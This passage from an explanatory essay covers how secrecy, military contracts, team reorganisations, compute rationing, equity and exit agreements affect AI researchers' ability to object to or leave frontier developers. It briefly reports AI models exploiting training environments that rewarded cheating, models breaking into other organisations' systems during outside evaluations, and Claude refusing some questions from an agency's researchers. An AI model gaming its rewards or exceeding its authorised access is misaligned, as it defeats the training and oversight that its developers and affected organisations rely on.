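Much less is publicly known about state control of AI research in China. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly because they might reveal confidential information. This is consistent with the reported passport restrictions at DeepSeek. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and travel restrictions do not amount to a secret national project. But the restrictions suggest that the Chinese state regards these researchers' knowledge as a national asset, even when they work for private companies.

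The AI Security Institute, Britain's best-known government AI team, is fairly open by comparison. It tests companies' models, sometimes before release, and publishes some of its findings, though it has to protect what the companies tell it. It is a poor guide to the intelligence agencies' AI work, and an older case suggests that those agencies can keep a discovery secret for decades. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, worked out the principles of public-key cryptography in the early 1970s. Academics in the United States soon discovered them independently and became famous for it, but GCHQ didn't acknowledge its own work until 1997. Intelligence staff who disclose secrets without authority commit a crime under the Official Secrets Act, and they can't use the public interest as a defence.

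### When company staff refuse military work

In 2018, Google employees successfully opposed the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 of them signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, arguing that Google should not be in "the business of war", and about a dozen reportedly resigned. Google replied that its work was for non-offensive purposes, but in June it said it wouldn't renew the contract. It then published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

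In a smaller protest at Google, nine engineers objected to secrecy itself. They refused to build an air gap that the company needed to win more sensitive government contracts, because they could see that it would allow work they would know nothing about.

The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, and Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025. The protest seems to have kept Google out of Maven for a while without stopping the programme.

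The larger dispute of 2026 was between Anthropic and the government. Anthropic already supplied Claude for classified use, but insisted on contract terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose, and argued that a supplier shouldn't decide which military operations go ahead. When Anthropic refused, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, declared it a "supply chain risk". According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), he made the formal determination on 3 March, under two laws.

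Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sided with Anthropic, signing an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, to ask their own leaders to hold to the same limits. In March, more than 30 of them, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court. OpenAI nevertheless made its own deal for classified use within hours of the breakdown, saying that it included protections on the same issues. In April, more than 600 Google employees asked Pichai to refuse all classified military work, arguing that harmful uses could happen without their knowledge. Google reportedly signed a classified agreement at about the same time.

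The courts have split over Anthropic's case. In August, a federal judge in California threw out one of the company's two supply chain risk designations, the one based on a law about sabotage by an "adversary". She found "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

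The second law covers risks from "any person", and the majority held that it doesn't require bad intent. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had given up its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. They also relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer some questions from researchers at one agency. The dissenting judge would have required malice under this law too. Anthropic has challenged the ruling.

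The two courts disagreed most sharply about why the government acted. The California judge saw the action as punishment for speaking out. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the appeals court found no connection to Anthropic's public advocacy and attributed the action to the company's refusal of a contract term. If the appeals court is right, a company may criticise the government's use of AI but can lose its place in the supply chain for writing the same criticism into a contract.

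### Who objects inside government AI programmes?

Very few people inside government AI programmes have objected publicly because they thought the work was dangerous. Nicolas Chaillan, the US Air Force's first chief software officer, resigned publicly in 2021, but he complained that the Pentagon was moving too slowly and losing to China. In a closer example, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told *+972 Magazine* in 2024 about Lavender, an AI system that they said had marked tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants, with little human checking before strikes. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. As far as the published account shows, the officers had used the system rather than built it.

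This silence could have several causes. Companies train most of the strongest models, so few government scientists may be in a position to object to building one. People with strong objections to military work are less likely to apply for it. Those who do object may use confidential channels or leave quietly, as Rotblat did.

People inside a secret project may object to it without outsiders knowing. The only person who left Los Alamos on moral grounds had agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, so an outsider looking for such people in 1950 would have found none.

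### How well does the atomic comparison fit?

Some lessons of 1945 apply fairly directly to AI. Compartmentalisation reduces the number of people who know enough to object, even if no one intends it to. If people have to raise objections through the managers they are criticising, those objections can arrive too late. And if a race justifies the work, people inside need to know how the rival is doing to judge whether the work is still justified. Rotblat left when he learned that Germany had stopped. An AI researcher who works on a dangerous system only because China might build it first likewise depends on intelligence that governments and executives may not share.

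The comparison works less well for the objectors' aims. Franck and Szilard objected to how the government planned to use the bomb, a decision that one official, the president, would make. They didn't ask anyone to stop building it. Many critics of advanced AI think the danger may begin during development, before anyone has decided to use the system. A petition that reached the right official a month after the training run might be useless. Rotblat's refusal to keep working on the bomb is the closer parallel.

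The Soviet Union received detailed atomic bomb designs from Fuchs and Hall but still needed years to build reactors and produce plutonium. Someone who steals a model's weights needs only enough chips to run them. This makes the security case for a closed state project stronger than it was in 1945, but the case for keeping general methods secret is weaker because so many people at competing companies already know most of them.

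For the people inside, perhaps the biggest difference between atomic weapons research and AI development today is the number of employers. A Chicago chemist who wanted to work on atomic weapons after the war needed a clearance from the same government she had petitioned. An AI researcher who falls out with one company can usually find work at another, at least while several are competing for staff. A single national project would take away much of that freedom, which researchers who objected would be the most likely to need.

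## What happens when researchers are moved between teams or companies?

Most moves inside a frontier developer have nothing to do with danger or dissent. In November 2026, OpenAI broke up its robotics team and spread the staff across research and product groups. According to Ryan's *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models*, the company's reason was that its general-purpose models could now handle robotics without a separate organisation. A company that breaks up a safety team may have a similarly ordinary reason. Still, a move can determine who learns about a hidden project, who gets to finish an experiment, and whether anyone outside a product group checks its work.

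The moves take several forms:

- A company assigns someone to a secret project. In July 2024, OpenAI took Aleksander Madry off the team he led, which assessed catastrophic risks, and put him on what Altman described only as a new and very important research project.
- A company dissolves a safety team and places its members in research or product groups.
- A company gives a team's leader a new title but no team.
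- A company reassigns people in an emergency, usually for a limited time.
- A rival hires them.

A company can also steer researchers without moving anyone, by deciding whose experiments get chips.

### The teams OpenAI broke up

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, that would try to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, days after both leaders resigned. Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) reports that the company reassigned the remaining 25 or so people internally. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said they wanted tight feedback and rigorous testing of models under development, which meant less emphasis on theoretical work for future ones.

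OpenAI put its co-founder John Schulman in charge of alignment research, but he left for Anthropic in August, saying that lack of support wasn't the reason. Less than ten days after dissolving its Superalignment team, OpenAI announced a safety committee of its board. Fortune (2024) reports that the committee had 90 days to review the company's safeguards. A board committee can question a launch, but it doesn't do the research that the team was meant to do.

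OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI, ended in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI* reports that the team's economists moved under the company's new chief economist and its other members joined other teams. One member left soon afterwards, telling colleagues that she couldn't see where at OpenAI she could continue her kind of policy research.

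The third team, Mission Alignment, had the job of promoting OpenAI's mission to staff and the public. OpenAI created it in September 2024 and had disbanded it by February 2026, when Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that its seven employees had moved to other teams. OpenAI called this routine reorganisation at a fast-moving company. Because of the team's name, some coverage, including TechCrunch's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, confused it with OpenAI's alignment researchers, who try to make models follow human intent. Mission Alignment didn't do that research, so disbanding it probably had little effect on OpenAI's technical safety work.

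Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist", a role studying how AI will change the world. Five months later, he announced that he was leaving. According to AInauten's *OpenAI's Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026), he told staff that no single incident was behind his decision. His statement doesn't support the idea that the new title was a way of pushing him out, but it doesn't rule it out.

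### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

In July 2026, OpenAI placed all its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its head of alignment, who became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, left. In a memo seen by Zeff, a *Wired* reporter, chief research officer Mark Chen told staff that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them sooner, so it had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He wanted safety staff to have an earlier influence on decisions about models and launches.

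In August, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which Madry used to lead, and given the work to senior staff in existing teams. Infobae's *OpenAI elimina el equipo dedicado a analizar los riesgos* (2026) lists the team's subjects as persuasion, cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and models that can copy or adapt themselves. But an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026), "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that the leaders for each subject all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

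In both accounts, separate people are responsible for separate dangers. The accounts differ mainly on whether that still counts as a team. In practice, it matters whether anyone looks at all the dangers together and can stop a launch. OpenAI's answer suggests that Jain looks at them together, but it doesn't make clear who has the final word on a launch.

OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness. Scandinaro now works on AI that can improve itself, which is a narrower but arguably more important job, so the move isn't obviously a demotion.

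### Anthropic's emergency and Meta's regrouping

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, disclosed the largest emergency reassignment. The company had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers had rotated out of pretraining and reinforcement learning to help with security and safeguards. Product teams paused most new features. The effort began in early April, so it was not a response to the summer's incidents. Anthropic's stated reason was that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, because Mythos was worth stealing and staff were running many autonomous agents.

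Each team had to meet strict criteria before its members could return to their old work, and most teams had met them by early summer. The company says that fewer accounts now have standing access to model weights and that its computing clusters block outgoing traffic by default. It admits that it had paid too little attention to evaluations, especially those run by outside firms, during which its models broke into other organisations' systems. A written condition for returning makes a temporary move much less worrying for the people involved than a permanent transfer. It also gives managers a way to decide when people should return that doesn't depend on whether the next product is late.

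Meta's moves in 2025 were bigger and less orderly. In June it gathered its AI staff into Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, who had run the data company Scale AI. In August it split the organisation into four groups: the secretive TBD Lab, the older research lab FAIR, a product group and an infrastructure group. In October it cut about 600 jobs, none of them in TBD Lab, and encouraged the people affected to apply for other jobs at Meta. Wang justified the cuts by saying that a smaller organisation would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. FAIR had long published much of its research, and Wang wanted its ideas to feed into TBD Lab's training runs, so work that began in an open group could end up in a closed one even if the researchers who started it stayed at FAIR.

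### Computing power as a lever

A lack of computing power can lead researchers to move without a manager ordering a transfer. Criddle (2026) reports in *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* that researchers at OpenAI, as at other large technology companies, have to ask top executives for computing "credits". Several people close to the company told her that requests from researchers who didn't work on language models often failed, or brought too little to test their ideas. Those researchers can change subject, join a better-funded team or leave.

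Superalignment is the best-known case. OpenAI promised the team 20% of "the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years", which is ambiguous. If *C* is the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, the promise could mean 0.2*C* in every year, or 0.2*C* in total, which is 0.05*C* a year. *C* is fixed, so the team's share of OpenAI's computing power shrinks as the company buys more chips. If total capacity tripled every year (an invented rate), 0.05*C* would be 5% of the total in the first year and about 0.2% in the fourth.

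One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team which reading was right, and that OpenAI might have left most of the computing power until the fourth year. OpenAI had also written that it expected many teams to contribute to the goal, so some of the 20% may have been for other teams. But about half a dozen sources agreed that the team never got anything close to 20%. It had an ordinary quarterly budget, and executives routinely refused its requests for "flex" compute, the extra capacity that researchers can ask for between budget meetings. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. The team published one substantial experiment, on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, but a source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

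Five sources said that the chip shortage got worse after Altman returned as chief executive, though another said that it had been there from the start. Sutskever had voted to remove Altman in November 2023, so the worsening could have been retaliation, but Kahn doesn't report that any of his sources alleged this. Sutskever also stopped working at OpenAI after the failed dismissal, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. That would explain the worsening shortage without retaliation.

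OpenAI also limits resources for people who aren't working on safety. Jerry Tworek, who led its work on reasoning models, wanted to study how a model could keep learning after training. According to people close to him, executives turned down his requests for chips and staff, and he left in January 2026 after a stand-off with Pachocki. People familiar with the dispute said that Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought the existing kind of language model was more promising. Chips are scarce, and giving them to the more promising idea is a good way to ration them.

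Chen denied that OpenAI was neglecting long-term research, saying that such research gets most of the company's computing power and includes hundreds of projects that researchers started themselves. His statement could be true even if the complaints are fair, because his total would include long-term research on language models. Figures for each area of research, including safety, would help to settle the matter.

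### Moving to a rival

On 14 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it had rehired Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, three founding members of Thinking Machines Lab, the startup run by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati. Kahn and Goldman (2026) report conflicting accounts of Zoph's exit in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*. Murati reportedly told staff that she had dismissed him for "unethical conduct". Fidji Simo, the OpenAI executive who hired him, wrote that Zoph had told Murati two days earlier that he was thinking of leaving, and that OpenAI didn't share the concerns about him. Nobody has publicly established which account is right.

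A former OpenAI researcher in touch with staff at Thinking Machines said the departures were mainly about money. Established companies can offer more cash, shares that are easier to sell, and more chips. Startups founded by well-known researchers have trouble matching this, and Meta hired co-founders away from both Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence. The former researcher suggested that Simo also saw a chance to damage Thinking Machines' fundraising, but this is speculation.

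Safety staff also change employers. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI, to continue the kind of research he had led at OpenAI. Andrea Vallone, who led OpenAI's research on how its models should behave, joined Anthropic in January 2026. Two people familiar with her exit told Criddle that OpenAI had given her an "impossible" mission to protect the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. Scandinaro moved from Anthropic to OpenAI.

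Researchers who move between companies take knowledge with them. They can't lawfully take documents or pass on trade secrets, but they still remember which approaches failed. When that knowledge helps make models more capable, it narrows the leading company's advantage, which Bostrom thought would leave less time for precautions. The spread of safety methods is mostly good, since a technique that works at one company probably works at another. The public learns very little from these moves, because researchers who change companies usually owe confidentiality to both employers.

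The old employer also loses knowledge. A new head of safety can read the test results but may not know why a colleague distrusted one of them. OpenAI's Preparedness team had at least three leaders in under three years. Promoting Jain in 2026 should have limited the loss, because Jain already led safety teams at the company. However, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) relays a *Wired* report that the teams aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a "messy reorganization" that August.

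### Non-competes

A non-compete clause bars someone from working for a rival for a set time after leaving a job. California enforces almost none of them, which is one reason Zoph could join OpenAI the day he left Thinking Machines. British courts will enforce one if it goes no further than reasonably necessary to protect the employer's legitimate interests.

*Business Insider* reported in April 2025 that some British staff at Google DeepMind, which is based in London, had six-month non-competes and that some senior researchers had year-long ones, generally on full pay. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that people at DeepMind contacted him every week, desperate to escape these terms. Microsoft might want to hire them. Google said that its contracts were in line with market standards and that it used non-competes selectively because the work was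 sensitive.

If an insider's knowledge is worth a head start of about two and a half months, as Shlegeris guessed, a six-month non-compete outlasts most of that knowledge's value, and a year looks excessive for ordinary research. A year looks more reasonable for something like o1, which OpenAI kept secret for ten months. But a year away from a fast-moving field harms a researcher by more than the lost pay. For someone who wants to leave because the work seems dangerous, a non-compete also blocks the easiest alternative, safety research at another developer.

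### Does spreading safety staff across teams weaken them?

The companies' case for spreading safety staff out is mostly about timing. A separate team may see a model only when it's nearly finished, when changes are expensive and everyone wants to launch. Someone who works alongside the developers can object to a training method before they use it. Anthropic made a related argument when recruiting for a safety research team that works closely with the staff who build its safeguards, saying the researchers would quickly find out whether their ideas worked in real products. Warnings sent to a central team can also get filed and forgotten, as The Next Web points out.

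Critics reply that a safety team inside the research organisation has less power to delay a product, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Its members depend on managers for promotion and chips, and those managers want the model to succeed. Splitting the work by subject also makes combined risks harder to notice. One group might find a model slightly better at hacking, while another finds it slightly more inclined to ignore instructions. Each result might be acceptable by itself, so nobody would worry about the combination without seeing both.

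OpenAI's record doesn't clearly favour either arrangement. In May 2024 it still had a separate Preparedness team, yet staff got only nine days to test GPT-4o's safety before launch, according to Fortune (2024). The Superalignment team was also separate, and it couldn't get chips. In August 2026, after the reorganisation, the company slowed work on GPT-6 Astra because of the model's hacking ability. OpenAI hasn't made clear who made that decision, so it's hard to credit the new structure, but the reorganisation evidently didn't stop the company from holding back.

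Anthropic's repair of its training environments in April is a better guide. Some of these environments, the tasks a model practises on during reinforcement learning, rewarded cheating. Anthropic froze changes for about a month and asked the people who had built the environments to fix them, since they knew them best. But separate teams monitored quality, and every repaired environment had to pass a new review before it could be used again. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. Even then, human reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed the automated warnings and left flawed environments in training for too long.

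Spreading safety researchers out probably helps with finding and fixing problems but hurts decisions about whether a model is safe enough to use. Those decisions need people whose budget and careers don't depend on the launch. Outside evaluators could do part of this work, but they depend on the company for access. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that when OpenAI ran a pilot with embedded researchers from the non-profits METR and Redwood Research, METR said the company had redacted some of the findings it could share.

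## What makes it hard for staff to object or leave?

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people who are unhappy with an organisation can either leave it (exit) or complain and try to change it (voice). Loyalty makes them slower to leave and sometimes more willing to complain. An employee who thinks a frontier developer's work is dangerous has the same options, and can combine them by resigning and then criticising the company in public. Staying and keeping quiet is usually the easiest choice, at least in the short run.

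Hirschman also noted that people can't always escape the harm an organization does by leaving it. Someone who stops buying a bad car no longer suffers from it, but an official who resigns over a foreign policy still has to live in the country that pursues it. Likewise, a researcher who quits because AI might cause a disaster is still just as exposed to that disaster, so leaving can seem like giving up influence for nothing.

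### Shares that haven't vested

In an invented example, a company grants a new researcher $4 million in shares that vest evenly over four years. After 18 months, $1.5 million has vested, and a researcher who leaves then gives up the other $2.5 million. Each further month of work earns about $83,000 in shares on top of the salary.

If the share price then rises tenfold, the researcher would keep $15 million by leaving but give up $25 million. A rising price therefore increases the amount the researcher would lose by leaving, but it also makes the researcher better able to afford that loss.

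Some companies vest no shares until a new employee has worked there for a minimum period. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over the dangers of AI in September 2026, had worked there for four months and needed six for any shares to vest, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He left with no Anthropic shares and said he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer.

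Even vested shares are hard to sell while a company is private, because staff usually have to wait for it to arrange a sale. Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026 with about $700,000 in shares, which he couldn't sell until the company went public and a lock-up period ended. Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*, quotes him calling this a "huge proportion of my net worth". Former employees with unsold shares lose money if their criticism hurts the company. Ho still publicly called the frontier companies overvalued within a day of leaving, but his complaint was about business rather than danger.

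### What Anthropic's listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. An employee who received options on $1 million of stock in 2024 would on average have about $66 million once it vests, according to Weinberg's *New York Times* analysis, *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*.

Estimates of how many people at Anthropic became millionaires vary a lot. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper* cites an estimate from Hill.com, which tracks private shares, that 5,100 of about 5,300 employees have more than $1 million each. Mediafax's *Mii de angajați ai Anthropic au devenit milionari peste noapte* (2026) cites the research firm Sacra's estimate of only about 2,800, including former staff.

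Mediafax, citing Anthropic's filing, reports that at the end of September, holders of the company's stock options had paper gains of about $119 billion, of which about $73 billion had vested. If all staff left, they would lose roughly the remaining $46 billion. That averages nearly $9 million per employee, but a few early hires probably hold much of it.

The listing makes leaving easier in one way, because staff can start selling their vested shares. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that they could sell 10% on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company's first results. After that, they must sell through trading plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many must wait 60 days after making a plan before they can sell. The prospectus staggers the release of insiders' shares well into 2027, according to Financial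 Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. The listing also weakens one threat against critics, because a company can't easily keep former employees from selling on the stock exchange, as it could shut them out of the only available share sale when it was private.

The trading plans could still trap an employee who discovers a serious hidden danger. US law generally doesn't let people set up such a plan while they know important unpublished information about the company, so the employee might be unable to arrange a new sale until the company disclosed the danger.

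Staff who plan to give their money away also have an incentive to stay. Anthropic matches its earlier hires' charity pledges three to one, on up to half of their vested shares, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*. If that match applied to the $2.5 million in the invented example, a researcher who stayed until it vested could pledge half and direct $5 million to charity, including the match.

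Andrew Benson of Hill.com said that very few people had left Anthropic and that staff understood what they might give up by leaving. But the company was good at keeping people before its shares were worth this much. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* cites a 2025 study by the venture firm SignalFire, which found that 80% of people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, compared with 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Amodei credits the company's mission. Retention figures don't show whether people stay for the money or because they believe in the work, and many presumably stay for both reasons.

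### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI's old exit agreements banned departing staff for life from criticising the company. Staff who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity (shares they had already earned), according to a passage by the journalist Kelsey Piper that the programmer Simon Willison reposted.

Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign away his right to criticise OpenAI when he left in 2024. He estimated that the shares he risked losing were worth at least 85% of his family's net worth. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had made when he joined. He didn't yet know what he would want to say about the company, and he admitted being a bit scared of media attention. People who signed gave up the right to criticise OpenAI for life, before they could know how much they would need it.

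Vox made the terms public on 17 May 2024 in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024). The next day, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He apologised for the provision and said he hadn't known about it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

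Vox then published documents that made these apologies harder to accept. Kwon had signed a letter telling a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days to keep any vested units. In April 2023, Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that handled OpenAI's equity. The papers let OpenAI reduce a dismissed employee's vested holdings to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion" and choose who took part in share sales. Altman's signature doesn't prove that he had read every clause. But Fortune (2025) reports that Todor Markov, one of twelve former employees who tried to weigh in on Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, alleged in a court declaration that Altman had lied to staff about how much he knew. Markov had by then moved to Anthropic.

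OpenAI also put people under time pressure to sign, and most gave in. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. When one person asked for two more weeks, a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity".

When one man refused to sign and sought legal advice, OpenAI stopped saying it could cancel his shares and instead threatened to exclude him from future sales unless he signed. He would still own the shares but might never be able to sell them. Altman's statement that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity could therefore be true even though the company had used that equity to pressure people. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it didn't expect this to change.

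On 23 May, OpenAI told former staff in writing that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. NBC Los Angeles reports that the company also promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former staff from existing ones, unless the obligation was mutual. Under this policy, Kokotajlo could keep the shares he had expected to lose.

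It was hard to tell how many former employees OpenAI had released from their non-disparagement terms. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that "a majority" had been released. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on an online forum, noted that few people had publicly confirmed their release. Some may not have wanted attention, but anyone still bound by the old terms couldn't have said so.

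In a letter of 1 July 2024, whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements illegally restricted staff from raising concerns, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The SEC protects people who report possible breaches of investment law. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that the agreements seemed to require staff to ask permission before they went to a regulator. OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to stop them. A month after the letter, US senator Grassley (2024) asked Altman how many requests for permission the company had received since 2023, and which of them it had allowed. The whistleblowers' claims are allegations, and OpenAI had already dropped its standard ban on criticism when they wrote to the SEC.

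Other AI companies besides OpenAI have used terms like these. In July 2024, an Anthropic co-founder confirmed that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements. He said Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity, was removing them and wouldn't enforce the old ones against people with safety concerns. When Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Meta, wrote a critical book about her time there, the company used an arbitration clause in her contract to stop her from promoting it.

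### Not being sure

An employee who is willing to risk the money may still not know whether they have reason to object. In a compartmentalised company, they might see one worrying test result without knowing whether another team has already fixed the problem. They can't discuss it freely with colleagues who aren't on the project's list, and showing it to an outside expert would usually break their confidentiality agreement. They can ask a lawyer about their rights, but most lawyers can't judge whether a model is dangerous.

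Staff in this situation can take too much reassurance from their colleagues' silence. Suppose an employee thinks there is a 50% chance that a hazard is real, and hears nobody object. If colleagues would speak up about a real hazard 80% of the time, and never about an imaginary one, their silence should lower her estimate to about 17%. But if they face the same pressures as she does and would speak up only 10% of the time, it should fall only to about 47%. An employee who overestimates how freely her colleagues talk will be reassured when she shouldn't be, and will then stay silent herself, which reassures her colleagues too.

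Managers usually know more than a researcher who thinks the work is too dangerous, so deferring to them is often reasonable. But the people best placed to correct her may also be the ones whose launch would suffer if she is right.

### Self-censorship

In principle, staff could tell outside reviewers what they won't tell their managers. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) propose that an independent party check whether a developer follows its own safety policy, but they warn that employees may withhold information from the reviewer or alter it.

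Some employees fear retaliation from managers or peers, while others think nothing will change even if they speak up. High pay gives them more to lose. Group rewards can make this worse. Homewood and colleagues cite a study in which employees were willing to be dishonest together when they all stood to gain. At a frontier developer, a launch or a higher valuation could be such a reward, and a person who delays a launch costs every colleague money.

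Staff may also worry about creating evidence. If a review records that the company knew of a danger and did nothing, someone could later use the record to prove negligence. An employee who wants to protect the company might avoid putting a concern in writing, even though managers find written concerns harder to ignore. Others don't know whether their confidentiality agreement lets them talk to the reviewer.

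Homewood and colleagues draw on research into auditing and related fields rather than a survey of AI staff, so their evidence shows what might happen at these companies but not how often. Their sources also differ, and one found that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior management. The paper recommends anonymous surveys, private interviews and a plain explanation of what confidentiality agreements allow. Anonymity would be difficult in a small closed team, though, because if only six people know a detail, whoever reported it must be one of them.

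### "Better us than them"

Many people at frontier developers believe the work is dangerous and do it anyway. The usual argument is that someone will build very powerful AI regardless, so it's better for a careful company to build it before a careless one does. Armstrong and colleagues call this belief enmity in their race model. An employee may also apply the argument to their own job, thinking that if they quit, someone less worried will replace them.

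If a company really is more careful than its closest rival, and would use its lead to take precautions, its staff might make the world more dangerous by stopping. But this argument holds only if the company stays careful under pressure and its progress doesn't spur everyone else to go faster. Employees at every company can believe theirs is the careful one, and most of them must be wrong. They hear about rivals mainly through gossip, so they can't easily check.

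Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would start skipping steps in its oversight. He also described what felt at times like "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which helped to justify pushing ahead. People can excuse almost anything at their own company by pointing to a rival's carelessness, as long as the rival still looks worse.

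How strong a researcher's argument for staying is depends on the job. If skilled researchers are scarce, losing one will probably slow a team that makes models more capable, so the claim that someone else would do the work anyway is weak. Safety researchers are hard to replace too, but when one leaves, work that would make the model safer is left undone. Safety staff therefore have a better argument for staying, as long as the company listens to them.

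### Influence, colleagues and access

Hirschman thought that the people who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave, which deprives it of its best critics. This is a good reason for a worried employee to stay. But he also saw how staying could go wrong, as it did for American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War and didn't resign. The worse the policy became, the more important it seemed to have a sensible person inside, so they never found a natural point to leave. It might help employees to decide in advance what would make them resign, though it's easy to relax that condition when the time comes.

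Some reasons to stay have little to do with whether the work is too dangerous. Employees like their colleagues and don't want to cause trouble for them. A safety researcher who leaves also loses access to the strongest models before their release and to the computing power needed to study them. Few places outside the companies can offer anything comparable.

A researcher on an H-1B, a common US visa for skilled foreign workers, generally has up to 60 days after a job ends to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. Someone with competing offers can usually manage that, but the deadline could frighten a junior engineer who has just criticised the industry in public. Nobody seems to have measured how many AI staff stay quiet for this reason.

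### How much bargaining power do staff have?

There is good evidence that these employees are less trapped than most workers. OpenAI expected to spend $6 billion on stock-based pay in 2025 and ended a vesting restriction on new hires that December. Fortune (2025) attributed the change to competition for talent, which had shifted power to sought-after employees, at least "for now". Judging by SignalFire's figures, about a third of OpenAI's recruits had left within two years. The firm also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. Leike and other safety researchers have found new jobs quickly.

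Hirschman expected complaints to carry more weight when people could credibly threaten to leave. That happened at OpenAI in November 2023, when most of the staff threatened to quit unless the board brought Altman back, and the board gave way within days. But Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* notes that the company's commercial prospects made their equity worth millions, and that Altman had arranged for most of them to move to Microsoft. The staff were therefore defending their money as well as their chief executive. A researcher who objects to a launch usually has much less support and risks their own shares.

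Companies also make some room for disagreement. OpenAI and Anthropic have published whistleblowing policies, and OpenAI and Google employees have openly opposed their own companies' military work. Anthropic's trading plans are partly meant to let executives discuss sensitive information with staff more freely, according to Mint, which could help worried employees get the facts. Amodei says Anthropic turns down talented applicants who don't fit its culture and looks for people "oriented toward the public benefit". Such people may be more willing than most to speak up about a danger, but they may also have joined because they already accepted the argument for building the technology.

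Researchers who can easily find another job benefit most from this when their complaint is about one company. If they think OpenAI is careless, they can go to Anthropic, often for similar pay. But moving to another AI company wouldn't resolve the objection that nobody should be building these systems yet. Researchers who believe that would have to give up most of their pay, access and colleagues at once.

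## Who has left over the dangers, and what did they say?

Some researchers have left frontier developers despite what they lost by leaving. The table lists the best-known people who resigned and gave a reason related to danger, along with a few whom the press often counts among them. A dash marks a case with no known reply from the company.

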